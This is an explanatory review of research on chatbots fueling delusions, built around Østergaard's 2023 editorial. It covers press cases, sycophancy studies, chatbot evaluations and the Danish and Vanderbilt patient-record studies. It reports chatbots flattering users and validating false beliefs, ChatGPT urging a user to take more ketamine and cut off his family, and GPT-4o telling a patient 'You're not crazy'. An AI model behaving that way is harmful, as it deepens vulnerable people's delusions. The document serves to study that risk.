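# Søren Dinesen Østergaard's warning that chatbots could fuel delusions

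## What the 2023 editorial predicted

In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that such chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. His editorial, *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*, appeared online in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that month and in print in November (volume 49, issue 6, pages 1418–1419). Two years later, newspapers began to report on people who seemed to have lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots, and the editorial became known as a prediction come true.

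Østergaard is a professor at Aarhus University and leads a research unit at the Department of Affective Disorders of its university hospital. He also builds machine-learning tools for psychiatry. In the journal's previous issue, Østergaard and Nielbo (2023) had objected to engineers' use of the psychiatric term "hallucinations" in *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*.

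### The terms

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, which are also listed in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

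Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the major diagnostic manuals list features of psychosis without defining it. The usual criteria for a delusion also do not clearly distinguish it from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking. A user who becomes sure that a chatbot is conscious may therefore hold an odd belief without being psychotic.

People prone to psychosis are those at higher risk of it, for example because of earlier illness, family history or early symptoms. Early symptoms tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that these are also the years of heaviest generative AI use. People at risk are hard to identify, even with a model that Østergaard's group trained on the health records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia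 or bipolar disorder within five years. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, about 13 of every 100 patients labelled high-risk later received one of the two diagnoses, as did about 5 of every 100 in the low-risk group. A warning addressed to "people prone to psychosis" therefore reaches many who will never fall ill, while some who will fall ill have no reason to think it applies to them.

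A generative chatbot is a program that writes a new reply to each message a user types. Its developers train the underlying model on large collections of text to learn statistical patterns. The model uses these patterns to produce one likely word after another until the reply is complete, and the result reads like fluent conversation. By January 2023, two months after its launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

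### The argument

Østergaard began by writing that correspondence with a chatbot is so realistic that users can easily come to feel they are writing to "a real person", in a sentence that Briefly's *The Emerging Problem of "AI Psychosis"* reproduces. Users can feel this even though they know there is no such person.

Computer scientists had known about that impression for decades. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and repeating them back to the user. People still credit chatbots with thoughts and feelings even when they know they are dealing with software. This is commonly called the "ELIZA effect", a term also used in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026).

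Østergaard also thought the mismatch itself could feed delusions in people more prone to psychosis, because it creates cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two beliefs that contradict each other.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Millions of people use chatbots every day, and a contradiction that nearly all of them tolerate cannot by itself explain why a few become deluded. *Speaking to no one*, a 2026 paper on a very similar tension, suggests a possible intermediate step. It describes a conflict between the appearance of a continuing relationship and the absence of anyone who could sustain it. Most users dismiss this conflict, but someone isolated or emotionally vulnerable may find it hard to bear, and may relieve it by deciding that the partner does exist and that something is holding it back or silencing it. This proposal is also theoretical and would need testing.

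Østergaard also argued that the opacity of generative AI leaves ample room for speculation and paranoia. Even a user who fully accepts that a chatbot is a program is left wondering how it can answer so well.

An exchange from February 2023, six months before the editorial, illustrates how a chatbot's answers can feed suspicion. The *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours with the new chatbot of Microsoft's search engine Bing and asked who had trained it. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names from textbook examples. When Roose asked whether these were real names, the chatbot said the trainers were using false names because they did not want it to know too much about them. Roine and colleagues explain that the model continues a conversation with probable text, and a question about false identities makes a story about concealment probable. A suspicious user could easily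 have taken the same reply for a disclosure. Roose found the conversation deeply unsettling, but when he later asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot went back to sounding like a search engine.

Long before chatbots, patients believed that radio and television were sending them personal messages, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats chatbots as a continuation of that pattern. The commentary does acknowledge one difference, that a fluent system that responds can seem authoritative or personal in a way that a broadcast cannot. How much this difference matters depends on what one expects the chatbot to do, and Østergaard's own examples differ on that point.

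### Five invented delusions

Østergaard illustrated the idea with five invented delusions, each of a type that psychiatrists have long recognised: persecution, reference, thought broadcasting, guilt and grandeur. A chatbot can be the object of such a delusion, meaning what the delusion is about. It can also help to build the delusion, either as a catalyst that sets off new symptoms or as an amplifier that worsens existing ones. Researchers proposed these roles later, after reviewing documented cases, but the roles also classify the 2023 examples well.

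In the example of persecution, as Dolan paraphrases it, the patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. The delusion is about the chatbot, but nothing the chatbot wrote need have prompted it, and it could have been about a telephone almost as easily. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a narrative review, links beliefs about surveillance more naturally to the algorithms that select what people see online than to chatbots.

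A delusion of reference is the conviction that ordinary events or messages carry a special meaning for oneself. Østergaard's imagined patient reads a chatbot's answers and is certain that it is writing to them personally, with a message whose content they are not allowed to reveal. The chatbot is again the object of the delusion, but this time the delusion is based on what it wrote. The belief has some truth in it, because a chatbot does respond to the one person who typed the question, unlike a television newsreader, who speaks to everybody.

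Thought broadcasting is the belief that one's private thoughts escape and reach other people. A chatbot would be the channel for those thoughts, and so again the object of the delusion. According to the narrative review on technology-themed delusions, chatbots lend themselves most directly to this type and to delusions of reference, because people readily see intentions behind a system that responds in natural language.

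A person with a delusion of guilt is convinced they have done serious wrong, out of all proportion to anything that happened. They may believe they have misused or damaged a chatbot, or used one to harm others. The guilt can be about the chatbot even if the chatbot wrote nothing to support the belief.

Only the example of grandeur, an inflated belief in one's own importance or powers, clearly depends on a conversation with the chatbot. This patient has been up all night corresponding with it, believes they have developed a hypothesis for carbon reduction that will save the planet, and has "just emailed it to Al Gore", the former US vice-president and climate campaigner. The delusion is about the patient's own discovery, which the chatbot helped to build. The example is only two sentences long, too short to tell whether the chatbot acted as catalyst or amplifier. The sleepless night would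 also make a psychiatrist consider mania, a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, in which case the illness may have started before the chat did.

How much the editorial predicted depends on the difference between delusions about chatbots and delusions caused by them. If people prone to psychosis form delusions about whatever technology is around, then delusions about chatbots were close to certain once chatbots became common, and they would show very little about harm. The same person might have become afraid of the television instead. The question in the editorial's title, whether chatbots will *generate* delusions, is harder to answer because it requires a view on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. The fifth of the editorial's examples, which is the closest to several of the stories later reported in the press, bears on this harder question,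 while the other four mainly concern delusions about chatbots.

### What he had to go on

In 2023, Østergaard had no patients to report, presented no data and did not estimate how often such delusions would occur. In an editorial on mania, *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he described his original concern as "merely based on speculation". Another follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), is subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". He recalled in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that, after experimenting with ChatGPT and similar programs, his "gut feeling" was that they could be risky for people prone to delusions.

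Dolan writes that there were no verified cases at the time. That is fair as a statement about clinical evidence, but an incident that people now group with such cases was already before an English court. Jaswant Singh Chail had tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, after a "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika called his plan "very wise". The court decided the case in 2023, and Nielsen and Osler include it among the most prominent instances of what the press calls AI psychosis.

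Østergaard worded his speculation firmly. As quoted by Roine and colleagues, he was "convinced that individuals prone to psychosis will experience, or are already experiencing", such delusions while using chatbots. This prediction was unlikely to turn out wrong, because it set no number or deadline, and a handful of cases among a hundred million users would satisfy it. The editorial gave no indication of whether to expect dozens of cases or hundreds of thousands. In February 2026, Kumari and Otermans (2026) wrote in *Chatbot psychosis* that there were still no population-level studies and that the scale of the problem remained unknown.

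Østergaard made two modest requests of clinicians, which MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* quotes. He asked them to be aware that chatbots could fuel delusions, and to get to know generative chatbots first-hand so they could understand what their patients may be reacting to and guide them accordingly. This advice holds up whichever version of the prediction is right, because a psychiatrist needs to know what these programs do whether a patient fears a chatbot or has spent the night drafting a climate plan with it.

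### What later accounts have added

Østergaard's editorial put forward the hypothesis that chatbots could fuel delusions. Some accounts also credit it with the term "AI psychosis", but without visible support. Its title refers to delusions in people prone to psychosis, and researchers who discuss the term connect it with the press. Roine and colleagues say media reports popularised it, and Nielsen and Osler, who also find it mainly in the media, cite articles from 2025. None of this establishes who coined the term.

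The label is also broader than Østergaard's warning, which was about delusions. One academic definition, which Nielsen and Osler criticise, includes any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. That would include worsening anxiety in a heavy chatbot user. Kumari and Otermans, who treat "chatbot psychosis" and "artificial intelligence psychosis" as synonyms, note that no formal diagnostic system recognises the condition. Some researchers use the phrase only as a convenient description. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, for example, states that it is not proposing a new syndrome.

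The idea that the danger comes from chatbots agreeing with their users also seems to be a later addition. Dolan writes that Østergaard argued in 2023 that the danger was greatest when "the bot obligingly confirms far‑fetched ideas". But in *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard cites the 2023 editorial for the general concern that chatbots might trigger or maintain delusions. He cites his 2025 follow-up for the proposal that the probable cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user whether or not the user is right. The passages that other writers quote from the 2023 text fit this division, since they are about conversation so realistic that it conflicts with what the user knows, and about a machine whose workings invite suspicion. The night of correspondence about carbon reduction comes closest to describing a chatbot that encourages its user, but even there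 the imagined patient mentions no praise.

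## The 2025 follow-ups: reported cases, flattery and mania

Views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 a month in May 2025 to more than 1,300 in June, according to Dolan. By then Østergaard had also received letters from chatbot users, journalists and, according to Aarhus University, especially users' relatives. Many of the letters described very long chatbot sessions in which an unusual idea had become a firm false belief.

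Dolan connects the jump in views with news coverage and with an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, markedly more flattering. The update fits the timing poorly, because OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The news coverage fits better, since the New York Times and Rolling Stone both ran long stories in June. So the view count reflects how many people had heard of the problem, not how common it was. The letters don't measure that either, because people are unlikely to write to a psychiatrist about uneventful chatbot use.

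### Two cases from the press

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who first used ChatGPT for office work. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The change began when he asked about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an artificial illusion. ChatGPT described him as one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. He spent up to 16 hours a day in conversation with it before he realised something was wrong.

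The New York Times published his story on 13 June 2025. The same day, the technology blogger John Gruber (2025) objected to its opening line about ChatGPT distorting Torres's sense of reality. Gruber accepted that the answers had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that they had caused them. His objection is harder to dismiss because Torres was already using ketamine, which can itself produce psychosis-like states, before he increased his intake. A newspaper story is not enough to separate the drug's effect from the chatbot's.

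Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie in Florida, had earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. His father described the case in *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*, a report by the local television station WPTV. Taylor had been using AI to write a novel and became attached to a chatbot persona he called "Juliet". In mid-April 2025 he received messages in which Juliet was being killed, and he mourned her as if she had been a person. On 25 April, after a fight with his father, he charged at police officers with a knife and they shot him dead.

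Taylor was clearly prone to psychosis. Al-Sibai reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* that he had stopped taking his psychiatric medication without his father's knowledge, which gave him another reason to relapse. He had also experimented with several chatbots, although Juliet appeared in ChatGPT. The evidence suggests more strongly that chatbot use worsened his psychosis than that it triggered it.

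The Rolling Stone article about Taylor came out in June 2025, but Aarhus University's account of the case misdates it to June 2024, ten months before he died. The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also dates from June 2025. Østergaard considers the case one of the two most extreme reported in the press, and stresses that such outcomes are very rare.

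### From guesswork to a research programme

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* received Østergaard's follow-up editorial on 24 July 2025 and accepted it two days later. It appeared in the October issue (volume 152, issue 4, pages 257–259). Its subtitle, "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", fairly describes the change, since Østergaard now had accounts of actual people, though he had not examined any of them for the editorial.

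Østergaard proposed three kinds of research. Mental health professionals should publish case reports, with their patients' consent, on delusions that emerged or worsened during chatbot use. Unlike a journalist, a clinician can examine the patient and judge whether the belief is a delusion. Researchers should also interview patients about their conversations with chatbots, mainly to generate ideas about how chatbots might fuel delusions. Most ambitiously, he proposed experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to chatbots, including some set to agree more or less readily.

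Only the experiments could isolate the chatbot's effect, but no ethics committee would let a researcher try to make somebody psychotic. The experiments can therefore detect small shifts in belief, but other evidence is needed to show whether those shifts lead to illness. Østergaard told his university that he was personally "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it.

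### How agreement could build a delusion

The mechanism he proposed in 2025 starts with how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that this yields sycophancy because people like information that supports what they already believe, so they rate validation highly, along with accuracy and kindness. Ratings only approximate what is good for the user, and a model tuned hard enough to earn high ratings drifts away from that aim.

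The April update to GPT-4o showed sycophancy on a large scale. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help shape its models. A few days later, it acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this raised mental health concerns. The update cannot explain Taylor's case because he lost Juliet in mid-April, before its release. If sycophancy contributed, it was the kind already present before the update.

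The rest of the proposed loop takes place in the conversation. A user offers a slightly odd idea, the chatbot affirms it, the user's conviction grows, and the next message contains a bolder version. Dohnány and colleagues add that this bolder version becomes part of the text from which the chatbot generates its next reply, so each side reinforces the other. They simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side raised it on the other. No humans took part, so this is evidence about how such models behave, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

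A little arithmetic shows how conviction can grow without evidence. This example is invented. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the idea that they have found a flaw in modern physics, which is odds of 1 to 9. They describe it to a chatbot, and it agrees. The rule for updating is

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the idea is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false).

The user starts by giving the idea a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement therefore doubles the odds, to 2 to 9 after one, 4 to 9 after two and 32 to 9 after five. Over those five agreements, the probability rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. But this chatbot was certain to agree whether the idea was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is one, and the user should still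 be at 10%.

Chandra and colleagues used a fuller model to test whether knowing about sycophancy protects users. The simulated user starts undecided about a claim and reasons perfectly from what the chatbot reports. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot either passes on a fact at random or gives whatever reply best supports the opinion, inventing one if necessary. When the chatbot always flattered, half the simulated users ended up at least 99% sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. Flattery in one reply out of ten measurably raised the rate.

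Restricting the flattering chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning the user also helped only partly. A user in the physics example who knew that the chatbot always agrees could ignore it, but the warned user in the simulation knows only that the chatbot may flatter, and has to work out how often it does so while also working out what is true.

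This result supports the mechanism but complicates Østergaard's version of it. If even a perfect reasoner can spiral, everyone is at risk from the loop, yet most people who get flattering answers do not become deluded, so something about the person must matter too. Dohnány and colleagues point to a well-documented tendency among people with psychosis to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. In the physics example, a user who let each agreement quadruple the odds would reach 88% confidence after three.

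Even 88% confidence is not a delusion, though, because the user in the example would presumably drop the idea if a physicist pointed out the mistake. The loop explains how a belief can become strong, but not why it would then stop responding to evidence, which is what psychiatrists treat as illness.

### Whether chatbots affirm delusions

Elaine Shen and colleagues directly tested the first link in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which JAMA Psychiatry published in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, based on a standard interview for people at risk, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they gave them to three versions of ChatGPT, which produced 474 replies. Clinicians who did not know which version had written each reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate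 or completely inappropriate.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 43 times as high as for ordinary messages (95% confidence interval 18 to 113). The figure was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. These are odds ratios, which are much larger than ratios of percentages when an outcome is common. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages and 70% of replies to psychotic ones had fallen short, the odds ratio would be about 44, although the second percentage is only 14 times the first. According to a JAMA Network news release, people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor, who are presumably also most likely to use the free version.

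ChatGPT could receive a poor rating without endorsing a delusion. An appropriate reply would recognise the symptoms, avoid reinforcing them, acknowledge the urgency and point to help, so a polite reply that failed to recognise the symptoms could be rated poorly. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the researchers have left separating these components to future studies. Each test also consisted of one message, whereas the reported cases developed over weeks.

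In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to those conditions. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave each tested model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 behaviours. Four of these, including endorsing a delusion, made up a "delusional" category.

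| Source of the replies | Share showing behaviours in the "delusional" category |
|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% |

The first row makes progress look larger than it was. Moore and colleagues picked these stretches because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any rerun would look better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the rerun lacked. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 under the same conditions, where the rate fell substantially, from about half to about one in six. Developers have released newer models since. But the improvement was not general. One version of Grok 4.20 remained at about 70%, and within a single company's range the newer or larger model was not reliably safer.

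The rate of delusional behaviours rose by about four percentage points for each 100 earlier messages that the researchers added. The scoring is imperfect, since the method agreed with human judgements about 78% of the time, and 18 people cannot represent all users. The test also didn't include people's reactions to the tested models' own replies, so the study shows how readily the models join a spiral that is already under way, but not whether they would have started one.

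### Whether agreement raises confidence

For the second link, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a puzzle from 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Most think of something like "goes up by two", but the rule in this study was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, the chatbot GPT-5.1 showed 557 participants new examples, and they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

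All the examples obeyed the true rule, but the way the chatbot chose them differed between groups. A confirming chatbot would show 8, 10, 12 to someone who thought the rule was steps of two, while a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14. A third group saw even numbers picked at random, and a fourth used the chatbot without special instructions about examples.

Among users of the uninstructed chatbot, confidence rose by 5 points and 5.9% found the rule. Among users of the confirming chatbot, confidence rose by 9.5 points and 8.4% found the rule, which was statistically equivalent. Among people given random examples, confidence fell by 57 points and 29.5% found the rule. The rise in confidence was modest, and the bigger effect was that people who were wrong never saw the example that would have made them doubt.

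Warmth seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share among users of the uninstructed version. If that pattern holds more widely, a chatbot that stopped praising users but kept supplying material that supported their beliefs would still cause most of the harm.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, not patients, and the median participant spent under six minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake. It is unclear whether the same thing happens with a belief about one's own destiny, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task is far from deeply held beliefs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because chats with a more sycophantic chatbot were associated with higher certainty, by a little under 0.2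 standard deviations, but not with more errors.

### Mania

Østergaard had meanwhile extended the warning to mania in a separate editorial in *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*. He thought some of the reported cases might well have been mania with psychotic symptoms. He suggested four ways a chatbot may fuel mania: it may boost an already elated mood and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts, feed heightened sexual impulses, and reduce the user's sleep. He compared the process to catching another person's emotions. He did not think that reinforcing false beliefs was the main problem in mania.

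To test this, he opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to have at least hypomania, a milder form of mania. By its third reply, the chatbot was telling him that he had "absolutely earned that thrill". It followed him from one idea to the next and asked for more. It drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress he claimed to have met at a family dinner, and it named and pitched a cryptocurrency company whose token would respond to the positions of the planets. He could only infer the fourth route, lost sleep, because he wrote that the conversation could have gone on all night but no one actually lost sleep in the test.

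When he stopped pretending and asked the chatbot whether it could identify the problem, it listed the risks accurately and praised him for pointing them out. He wondered whether a chatbot could run such an analysis in the background and adjust its tone without being asked.

Østergaard admits that this was a single conversation, that he held it to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on. He still thought the chatbot's tone was more likely than not typical. Shen and colleagues' results give him some independent support. In an exploratory analysis, grandiose messages drew inappropriate replies more often than messages expressing delusions did. A conversation with a psychiatrist playing a patient cannot show whether such replies lengthen or deepen a manic episode.

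Østergaard did not want to wait for the answer before acting. He advised people who know they are vulnerable, because of their own illness or severe mental illness in the family, to be very careful with chatbots, and said psychiatric services should tell patients and relatives this. Such warnings take little effort and are sensible even if the effect turns out to be small, but they would not reach someone like Torres.

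His proposal to governments would cover such people too. He wants laws requiring chatbots to pass thorough "psychological safety tests" before release, so that regulators do not act as late as they did with social media. The editorial does not specify what the tests would measure or who would set the pass mark. Moore and colleagues' results suggest the tests would have to include long conversations, because a model that does well in a short exchange can do worse several hundred messages later. The researchers also caution against treating a good score on their evaluation as proof that a chatbot is clinically safe.

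## What patient records and case reports show

Testing what chatbots write does not establish whether anyone falls ill, so Østergaard's research group looked for cases in the electronic health records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard reported the results in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* (*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, 2026, volume 153, issue 4, pages 301–303).

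### The Danish records

The search covered 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and 12 June 2025. Staff had written 10.7 million notes in that time. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 matching notes on 126 patients.

Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes independently and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. For 38 patients, they judged the notes compatible with chatbot use having harmed the patient's mental health. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety each accounted for fewer than five. Some of these harms differ from the delusions Østergaard warned about in 2023, since a patient who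 uses a chatbot to count calories or look up suicide methods may be harmed without becoming delusional.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company, for something like talk therapy or to make sense of their symptoms. Another 20 got help with practical tasks.

These records can't be used to calculate how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. The 38 patients are 0.07% of all 53,974, but 38 is an undercount. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so much of the use probably never reached the notes, and the search missed any note that named only another product, such as Replika or Gemini. The same 38 are 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. That figure is probably too high, since a psychiatrist has more reason to write down a conversation that kept a patient awake than a request for a recipe. To calculate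 a rate, researchers would need to know how many of the patients used chatbots and ask all of them the same questions.

The definition of harm was also broad, covering both delusions that a chatbot stimulated and delusions that were merely about one. A patient who used ChatGPT and came to fear that it was spying on them could count. Privacy rules kept the researchers from describing individual patients, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11 had delusions of the second kind.

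The notes also cannot show that a chatbot caused the harm. To show that, the researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same patient without the chatbot, and they acknowledge that they don't. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient of his who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use may likewise be something that people do as they become ill. Sarma suggests that the chatbot may instead worsen an episode that would have happened anyway, or bring it forward.

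Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness of the technology among staff, and says the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". It probably did miss many patients, but they would include people whom chatbots had helped or left unaffected, so a larger count would not by itself be evidence of greater danger. He also says researchers now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is sensible as a precaution, though these records alone could not establish the risk.

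### The Vanderbilt records

A study from outside Østergaard's group followed in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues searched the centre's records to see how common these delusions were. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the study covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. The researchers searched for AI keywords and discarded records without a primary diagnosis involving psychosis, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Three raters then read the notes of the remaining 73 patients.

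The raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, which here means psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence of chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes (Лищук, 2026, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a report for the Russian science site N+1).

The Vanderbilt figure, 28 out of 215,712, is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. The Danish figure for delusions, 11 out of 53,974, is about one in 4,900. Their similarity is only weak confirmation, because both depend on what staff chose to write down. The Vanderbilt total also includes everyone who came for any kind of mental health care, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. The choice of hospital biases the figure upward, since staff who had seen no such patients would have had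 less reason to do the study.

Some patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, which fits the long-standing pattern of delusions about new technology. If the raters had counted every delusion that mentioned AI, they would have reported twice as many cases. However, some patients with no recorded use may still have used chatbots, so the two groups can't be cleanly separated.

### What part the chatbot played

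The raters also assigned each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis to one of four roles. The psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues had described the same four roles in *The Lancet*, and Torous explains them in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Лищук gives the number of patients in each role.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that the person already has | 18 |
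| Object | Is what the delusion is about | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a person who had none | 3 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 1 |

Deciding what role a chatbot played in a person's illness requires judging what would have happened without it. Torous imagines a person who is developing schizophrenia and begins to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably have developed anyway, so the chatbot is only the object of the delusion. In Torous's example of an amplifier, a patient manages an existing illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and they begin to withdraw from other people. A chatbot is a catalyst only if the person would have been unlikely to fall ill at all without it, which Torous considers very hard to prove. The Vanderbilt raters had to make such judgements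 from clinical notes, using a clinically unvalidated rating system.

The most striking result was that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. This can fit with the finding that the chatbot usually amplified existing symptoms, if it worsened first episodes that were already under way. A new-onset case is therefore not necessarily one that a chatbot started. At least seven of the amplifier patients must have been in a first episode, because only ten patients fell into the other three roles. Torous reserves "amplifier" for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so those patients would need a different label under his stricter definition.

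First episodes were less common in the comparison groups, at 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 neutral users. Sheffield suggested to Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The patients with AI psychosis were also significantly younger, and young people use chatbots more and are more likely to be having a first episode. Staff are also more likely to note that a patient uses a chatbot for something ordinary, such as recipes, if they have known the patient for years than if they have just met them in an emergency department.

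### Before and after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's documented sycophancy, but the numbers would also fit several other explanations.

The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it. At a constant rate, 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in the later period. Instead, the rate rose a little over fourfold, from about one case every four months to about one a month.

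Growing use could account for much or all of that increase. By late 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide, many times the number in early 2023. Worldwide figures are a poor guide to use among patients in Tennessee, but if four times as many of those patients used chatbots in the later period, nearly the same increase would have occurred with no change in the risk per user. Clinicians had also become more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer, especially once the press began covering the subject in 2025.

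The release date is also a poor guide to which model a patient used. ChatGPT was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 patients, so some of the others may have used a different company's chatbot. GPT-5 was also already the default for paying users almost eight months before the study ended. A better test would compare people who used more sycophantic models with people who used less sycophantic ones during the same months.

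### Case reports with chat logs

Neither group of researchers worked directly from the chatbot conversations. Some case reports did draw on them, and case reports were the first kind of evidence Østergaard called for in 2025.

One of the earliest case reports, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), came from San Francisco and described Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood well how language models work. She had never been psychotic or manic, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

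During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT at first warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

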